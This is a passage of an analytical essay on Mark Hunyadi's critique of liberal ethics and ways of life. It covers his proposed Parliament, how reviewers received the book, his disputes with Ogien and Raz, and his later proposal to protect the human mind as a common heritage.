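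Hunyadi lists the objections he expects. Who would sit in this Parliament, politicians or members of civil society? How would they be chosen, and whom would they represent? Over whom would they have authority, and how would they enforce their decisions? His answer to all of these questions is that anything will do (*tout sera bon*) if it helps common action to emerge. For now, it matters that the Parliament exists, and people can correct or redesign it later. He writes on page 91 that Marx lacked institutional imagination above all, and he evidently wants to avoid the same fault.

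The European Parliament is a precedent for starting before the details are settled. It began in 1952 as an assembly with few powers, made up of delegates from national parliaments, and voters have elected it directly only since 1979. But Hunyadi's answer does not address questions that determine what kind of body he is proposing. If his Parliament could only give advice, it would resemble the French office that held the hearing on robots. If it could ban care robots, it would matter a great deal whether its members were engineers, bishops or citizens drawn by lot, and its first members might resist any redesign.

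A more serious difficulty is that Hunyadi's plan for creating the Parliament is open to his own complaint about robots. He objects that nobody asked citizens whether they wanted a society full of robots, but he also writes that we should not be afraid to impose the new body. Citizens who are content with their robots could fairly object that nobody asked them about it. Hunyadi thinks waiting for a consensus would be unrealistic, given the inertia of the system and the passive support of the individuals it feeds. He therefore wants to hurry democratic time along "through struggle", without waiting for the usual procedures, negotiations and compromises.

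Hunyadi might reply that a place where people can discuss their way of life is not itself a way of life, and that someone has to set it up before anyone can be asked. This is a reasonable defence of a forum that only consults people, but a body with the power to redirect the economy would need a mandate from the people whose lives it changed. Whether he may skip the consensus therefore depends on the body's authority and legitimacy, so he cannot leave those questions until later.

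### The 2017 version and the rejected alternatives

Two years later, in his article on consensus, Hunyadi is more careful. He speaks only of "an institution" and says it would be presumptuous and arrogant to offer a ready-made plan. He asks readers to use their institutional imagination and points to the many initiatives, local and larger, that try to use digital tools for political action. He no longer proposes to bypass consensus. He hopes to start from a negative consensus, that people do not want computer programmers to take control of their future, and leaves positive agreement on an institution for later.

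The aim has changed as well. The new institution might, for example, produce a consensus on a plurality of ways of life instead of the single one that a very powerful industry dictates. This is easier to reconcile with liberalism, since a public body could keep a staffed ticket office open next to the app without declaring either way of life better. It would not settle every case, because a nursing home with money for either a robot or a night nurse must choose.

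Hunyadi also explains in this article where he disagrees with four writers whose diagnosis he shares: the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, the French essayist Éric Sadin, the Korean-born German philosopher Byung-Chul Han and the Swiss literary theorist Yves Citton. By his account, all four see an industry of algorithms taking away people's control over their lives, and recommend a change of attitude towards what the system produces, through individual or community action. He thinks such responses cannot restrain Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. In his view, collective action has to match the scale of the system that produces ways of life, and the tool for organising it is an institution.

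Hunyadi's objection about scale is reasonable, but he applies it too broadly. His example of community action is Stiegler's project in Plaine Commune, a grouping of towns north of Paris. Plaine Commune is a public authority, so the project was already collective and partly institutional, and its main limitation was its size. Hunyadi also recommends looking to local initiatives for the new institution. He can consistently consider them too small to change a way of life and still useful as trials for something larger, but then Stiegler's project looks like one of the trials he is asking for.

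## How the book was received and how Hunyadi later defended it

The easiest discussion of Hunyadi's book to find is in Spanish and Catalan, and it followed the book's translation. French-language reviews are hard to find online. Two reviews and an article are too few to show what philosophers in general thought of the book, and all three writers share Hunyadi's diagnosis. Hunyadi himself chose a tougher opponent, the liberal French philosopher Ruwen Ogien, and restated the book's case against him in 2019.

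### The first reviewers

Manuel de la Fuente reviewed the book in the autumn of 2015, when new parties in several European countries were calling for a change of system. In *La tiranía de los modos de vida* he notes that politicians were using the word "capitalism" in election campaigns, which would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. He doubts that this means much. In his view, the heads of government who went to the 2008 G20 summit in Washington to "refound capitalism" produced only an illusion of reform. Hunyadi similarly criticizes ethics committees for giving the impression that someone is keeping a critical eye on the system.

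De la Fuente also writes that institutions created small ethics as a strategy to legitimise the system, and that they turn individuals into automatons. The word "strategy" implies that someone planned this, yet he goes on to quote Hunyadi's statement that nobody planned ways of life. Even a friendly reader can slip from Hunyadi's account of unplanned effects into the conspiracy theory that Hunyadi rejects.

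A Catalan review, also called *La tiranía de los modos de vida* and apparently by Eudald Espluga Casademont, appeared in the philosophy journal *Enrahonar* in 2016. Espluga is more interested in moral philosophy than in elections, and he sums up the paradox as "ethics that paralyses ethics". He reports that Hunyadi keeps returning to the image of a hamster wheel, in which ethicists check that the wheel is safe and that nobody will pull a muscle, so that everyone can run without fear, but don't ask what is wrong with the wheel itself.

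According to Espluga, before Hunyadi turns to politics, he considers whether philosophers could distil all moral systems into one theory and judge the world by it. He argues that principles survive only because people already share a sense of what they are for, and that purer principles would take ethics even further from that sense. He also rejects keeping ethics private, as liberals ask people to do with religion. He thinks religion can survive in private because it is about saving the individual soul, whereas ethics needs shared meaning and common action.

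That contrast is too simple, because most religions also ask their members to act together, and in liberal states they do so through churches, schools and charities. Hunyadi would have to explain why people who share an idea of the good life can't do the same. The example of the smartphone town suggests an answer, since a parish that can observe its own feast days still has no power to keep a bank branch open.

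Espluga calls the book an excellent critical approach to political liberalism. He is ironic only about the Parliament, which he describes as one more bureaucratic outgrowth of the European Union. He also mentions that Hunyadi saw democratic potential in Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. By 2017, Hunyadi counted Facebook among the companies he wanted to restrain.

### Almazán Gómez's objection to the Parliament

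Almazán Gómez makes the fullest use of the paradox, and he is the only one of the three to argue against Hunyadi's remedy. He also gives the paradox a history, taken from Castoriadis. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, people looked to politics to solve human problems and took part in it in large numbers. Then the communist regimes collapsed, while pollution and nuclear accidents discredited the promises of technology. People lost confidence in politics and turned instead to an ethics of individual conduct, which Castoriadis called "ethics as a cover-up".

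This history fits Hunyadi's remark that ethics has never been so present, but it reverses his account of cause and effect. Hunyadi thinks small ethics keeps large questions out of public debate. If Castoriadis was right, people had already given up on politics and turned to ethics instead. In that case, abandoning small ethics would not be enough to bring politics back.

Almazán Gómez describes the Parliament more precisely than Hunyadi did in his essay on posthumanism. Citing page 87 of the book, he presents it as a virtual European institution in which the whole population could make binding decisions over the internet. Everyone would therefore sit in it. But unless people could also vote offline, the woman without a smartphone would need a device and an account to take part, even in a vote on whether people should have to have them.

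Almazán Gómez objects that Hunyadi too readily treats what people have in common as the same as what the state runs, and relies too much on conventional politics. He thinks people would first have to give up some dominant beliefs, such as the rationality of the market and the omnipotence of technology. They would also have to rebuild the material world on a scale that lets them answer for what they do.

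This is partly convincing, because if most people keep their present beliefs, a parliament open to all of them may well vote for the way of life they already have. But Almazán Gómez asks for a much larger change than Hunyadi does, and he doesn't say who would begin it. Laws can also change what people think. After Ireland banned smoking in pubs in 2004, support for the ban grew as people got used to it.

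### Ruwen Ogien's minimal ethics

Hunyadi's main liberal opponents in 2015 were Rawls and Habermas. Ogien (1949–2017) thought even their kind of ethics was too broad. Liberals traditionally ask the state to be neutral about how people live, and Ogien asked the same of everyone. In his "minimal ethics", nobody has moral grounds to condemn what other people do with their own lives, as long as they harm no one else. A man who wastes a talent for the piano may be foolish, but he does nothing immoral. Ogien therefore gave no special moral status to Aristotle's personal virtues, such as temperance, or to Kant's duties to oneself.

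Ogien also considered the idea of human dignity useless and dangerous. One of his examples was dwarf-tossing, a nightclub entertainment in which customers throw a person of short stature onto a mattress. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on it in the name of human dignity, although Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living this way, wanted to continue. Ogien argued that in such cases the idea of dignity is used to override people's consent. He called this paternalism, which means deciding what is good for people without regard to their opinion.

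Ogien said he started from no preconceived idea of morality. Hunyadi rightly doubts this, because anyone who sees people only as sources of free action, and morality only as protection from harm, already has a view of what social life is. But he mainly tries to show, by the same steps as in the book, that minimal ethics defeats one of Ogien's own goals, which is to protect the diversity of lifestyles, including those that others find ridiculous. Ogien protects individuals from officials and interfering neighbours, but not from the combined results of everyone else's free choices, which Hunyadi calls a "paternalism of the system".

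Hunyadi distinguishes his criticism from an earlier one by Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology. Jonas thought liberals neglected future generations because their ethics protects only people alive now. A liberal could accept that and extend the same protection to people not yet born. Hunyadi claims liberal ethics fails the living individuals it was designed for, which is harder for a liberal to accept.

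However, his argument depends on "lifestyles" and "ways of life", two terms that he himself tells readers to keep apart. Ogien wanted diverse lifestyles, and Hunyadi answers that everyone is subject to the same ways of life, but both can be true at once. In most liberal countries, people differ more openly in religion, diet and family life than their grandparents did, while nearly all of them carry a phone. To show that Ogien defeats his own goal, Hunyadi would need evidence that common expectations reduce the variety of lifestyles. Sometimes they do, as when a shepherd who has to claim his subsidies online can't live quite as his father did. But a gay teenager in a remote village may use the same technology to find friends and a life that the village did not offer.

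The word "paternalism" is also misleading. A paternalist acts for someone's own good, but in Hunyadi's account the system has no overall intention, for people's good or otherwise. A woman who has to apply for a job through an online portal is under pressure, but nobody has decided that portals are good for her. Ogien could therefore oppose every paternalist without contradicting himself. Still, Hunyadi has identified a serious gap in minimal ethics, which overlooks this loss of freedom.

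### Joseph Raz and the liberal reply

Some liberals can fill this gap. Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a legal and political philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the state should not be neutral about the good life. He valued autonomy, by which he meant that people partly shape their own lives, and he thought this takes more than being left alone. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide only small things like whether to eat now or later. Nobody is interfering with him, but he isn't autonomous, because he lacks an adequate range of worthwhile options. Raz held that a government can harm its citizens by failing to provide such options when it owes them. On this view, even the rule against harming others can give a government reason to act.

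Raz also recognised that society can demand autonomy. In a modern economy people have to choose their work and keep adapting to change, and he observed that nobody can prosper in one without being autonomous. This is close to what Hunyadi calls a way of life. Raz also did not think that individual rights could secure all the conditions of autonomy, because one person's interest can't oblige everyone else to maintain a culture for her. He regarded such a culture as a collective good.

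A follower of Raz could therefore object to the smartphone town if people without a phone could no longer bank, travel or follow their children's schooling. But Raz required an adequate range of options, and a range can stay adequate when a particular option disappears. A resident who can choose among careers, faiths and friends may be autonomous even if she arranges everything through a screen. Raz's followers could still criticise a working life of constant evaluation by asking whether the available options are worth having.

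The remaining disagreement is largely about institutions. Raz thought governments could support worthwhile ways of living through familiar means such as taxes and subsidies, whereas Hunyadi thinks existing institutions cannot judge ways of life at all. Hunyadi's criticism is effective against liberals who insist on neutrality, but in his essay's title he blames liberalism as a whole for paternalism.

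### Bioethics and data protection

In February 2018 Hunyadi presented his argument at a workshop on the governance of bioethics, part of the French national consultation. He proposed that ethicists look at the "ethical quality" of an action, meaning the way a person regards and addresses someone else, whatever the aim. He thinks people who practice small ethics miss this because they consider only results, whether they weigh costs against benefits or check for violations of dignity.

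His first example is a country that doesn't admit refugees. Its officials can explain that there isn't room for everyone and escort people back with dignity, or they can let them drown. Hunyadi says the result is identical, since the country takes nobody in either way. But in the second case the refugees die, which is easy to condemn using small ethics.

Hunyadi's other example is better. Posthumanists argue that if parents may improve a child through schooling, they may also improve her genes. Hunyadi answers that parents who educate a child treat her as someone who can learn to improve herself, while parents who alter her genes treat her as a mass of cells to shape. Habermas had similarly argued in *L'Avenir de la nature humaine* that an adolescent can challenge her upbringing but not a genetic design. But a technique doesn't always determine the attitude of the parents who use it. Few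 parents who vaccinate a baby without her consent regard her as a mass of cells.

Hunyadi's new test of ethical quality also fits awkwardly with the book. In 2015 he criticised Habermas for reducing social life to relations between persons, but the test is about how one person regards another. It could show that a care robot treats an old man as a machine in need of maintenance, but not that a society with robots in every home is undesirable.

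The consultation led to the bioethics law of August 2021. Legislators opened assisted reproduction to single women and female couples, and required doctors to tell patients when certain algorithms are used in their care. Both measures concern individual rights, as Hunyadi would have expected. Yet French law also forbids surrogacy and the sale of organs, even between consenting adults. These bans keep whole markets from forming, which is hard to reconcile with Hunyadi's view that small ethics never judges general developments. He could reply that the bans protect individual dignity, but that would mean small ethics can achieve more than he admits.

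The General Data Protection Regulation suits his argument better. Hunyadi notes that it gave people new rights, such as having their data erased or moved to another company, but left the business model in place. After European regulators rejected Meta's legal grounds for targeted advertising, the company in 2023 let users in the European Union choose between paying a monthly fee and accepting the advertisements, which turned a challenge to its business model into one more decision for each user. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million over this choice in 2025, but under a separate law on the power of large platforms.

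### From ways of life to the human mind

By 2020 Hunyadi was using the language of rights himself, in an essay that imagines democratic constitutions guaranteeing a "right to an open future". He writes that a traveller with a paper map explores, while a driver with satellite navigation follows a calculation, and that digital technology is making following a calculation the norm for all action. He compares the new right to the right to a healthy environment, which sounded utopian until France gave it constitutional force in 2005.

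Hunyadi still thinks that rights alone are not enough and that people need a common institution. He now suggests a "UN" for the digital world to keep several possible futures open.

The *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'esprit humain* (2024) combines rights with an institution. Inspired by the law of the sea, Hunyadi proposes declaring the human mind a common heritage of humanity. The United Nations convention of 1982 gave this status to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Nobody may own it, and anyone who wants to explore or exploit its minerals needs permission from the International Seabed Authority. A 2023 treaty on marine life set up separate bodies; it did not extend the Authority's powers to genetic resources, as Hunyadi claims it did.

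Hunyadi wants to protect "mental intimacy" as well as privacy. Privacy covers things people would rather keep hidden, such as a diagnosis. Mental intimacy is the particular way a person experiences the world, including her sense of time, and it contains no secret to reveal. Hunyadi also thinks digital tools differ from all earlier ones because their makers design them to serve the system's purposes along with the user's. He imagines a bicycle ride with his daughter during which the system uses his location to offer him a bargain on a fishing rod along the route.

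Hunyadi still makes much of the 2015 argument. Before people can do anything online, they need a device, a subscription, a password and an account. A customer who smiles at a cash machine instead of following its instructions gets no money. Hunyadi extends this criticism to generative AI. He grants that it could help the mind flourish as never before, but thinks people now use it mainly for economic growth or to organise society in ways that everyone else has to put up with.

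The subject is narrower than in 2015, however. Hunyadi now focuses mainly on digital technology and gives less attention to the duty to earn a living, his first example in *Esprit*.

The comparison with the seabed distinguishes the turn to rights from small ethics, which it otherwise resembles. No one can sell a personal share of a common heritage, so if the mind had the same status, a company would need more than a user's click on "accept" to gain access to it. This requirement goes beyond the consent that ethics committees check. It also revives Ogien's objection, because an authority that controlled access to people's minds could keep them from services they enjoy. A company that obtained a licence could present it as proof of good conduct, as companies do with a committee's approval in Hunyadi's account of ethical laundering.

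The seabed is also a discouraging precedent because the United States, home to all five companies that Hunyadi named in 2017, never ratified the 1982 convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters without going through the Authority.

Courts may also turn a right protecting the mind back into an individual claim. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. The ruling did not settle whether Chileans want to live with such devices. Legislators can use rights more broadly. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers cannot avoid the ban by getting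 their staff's consent.
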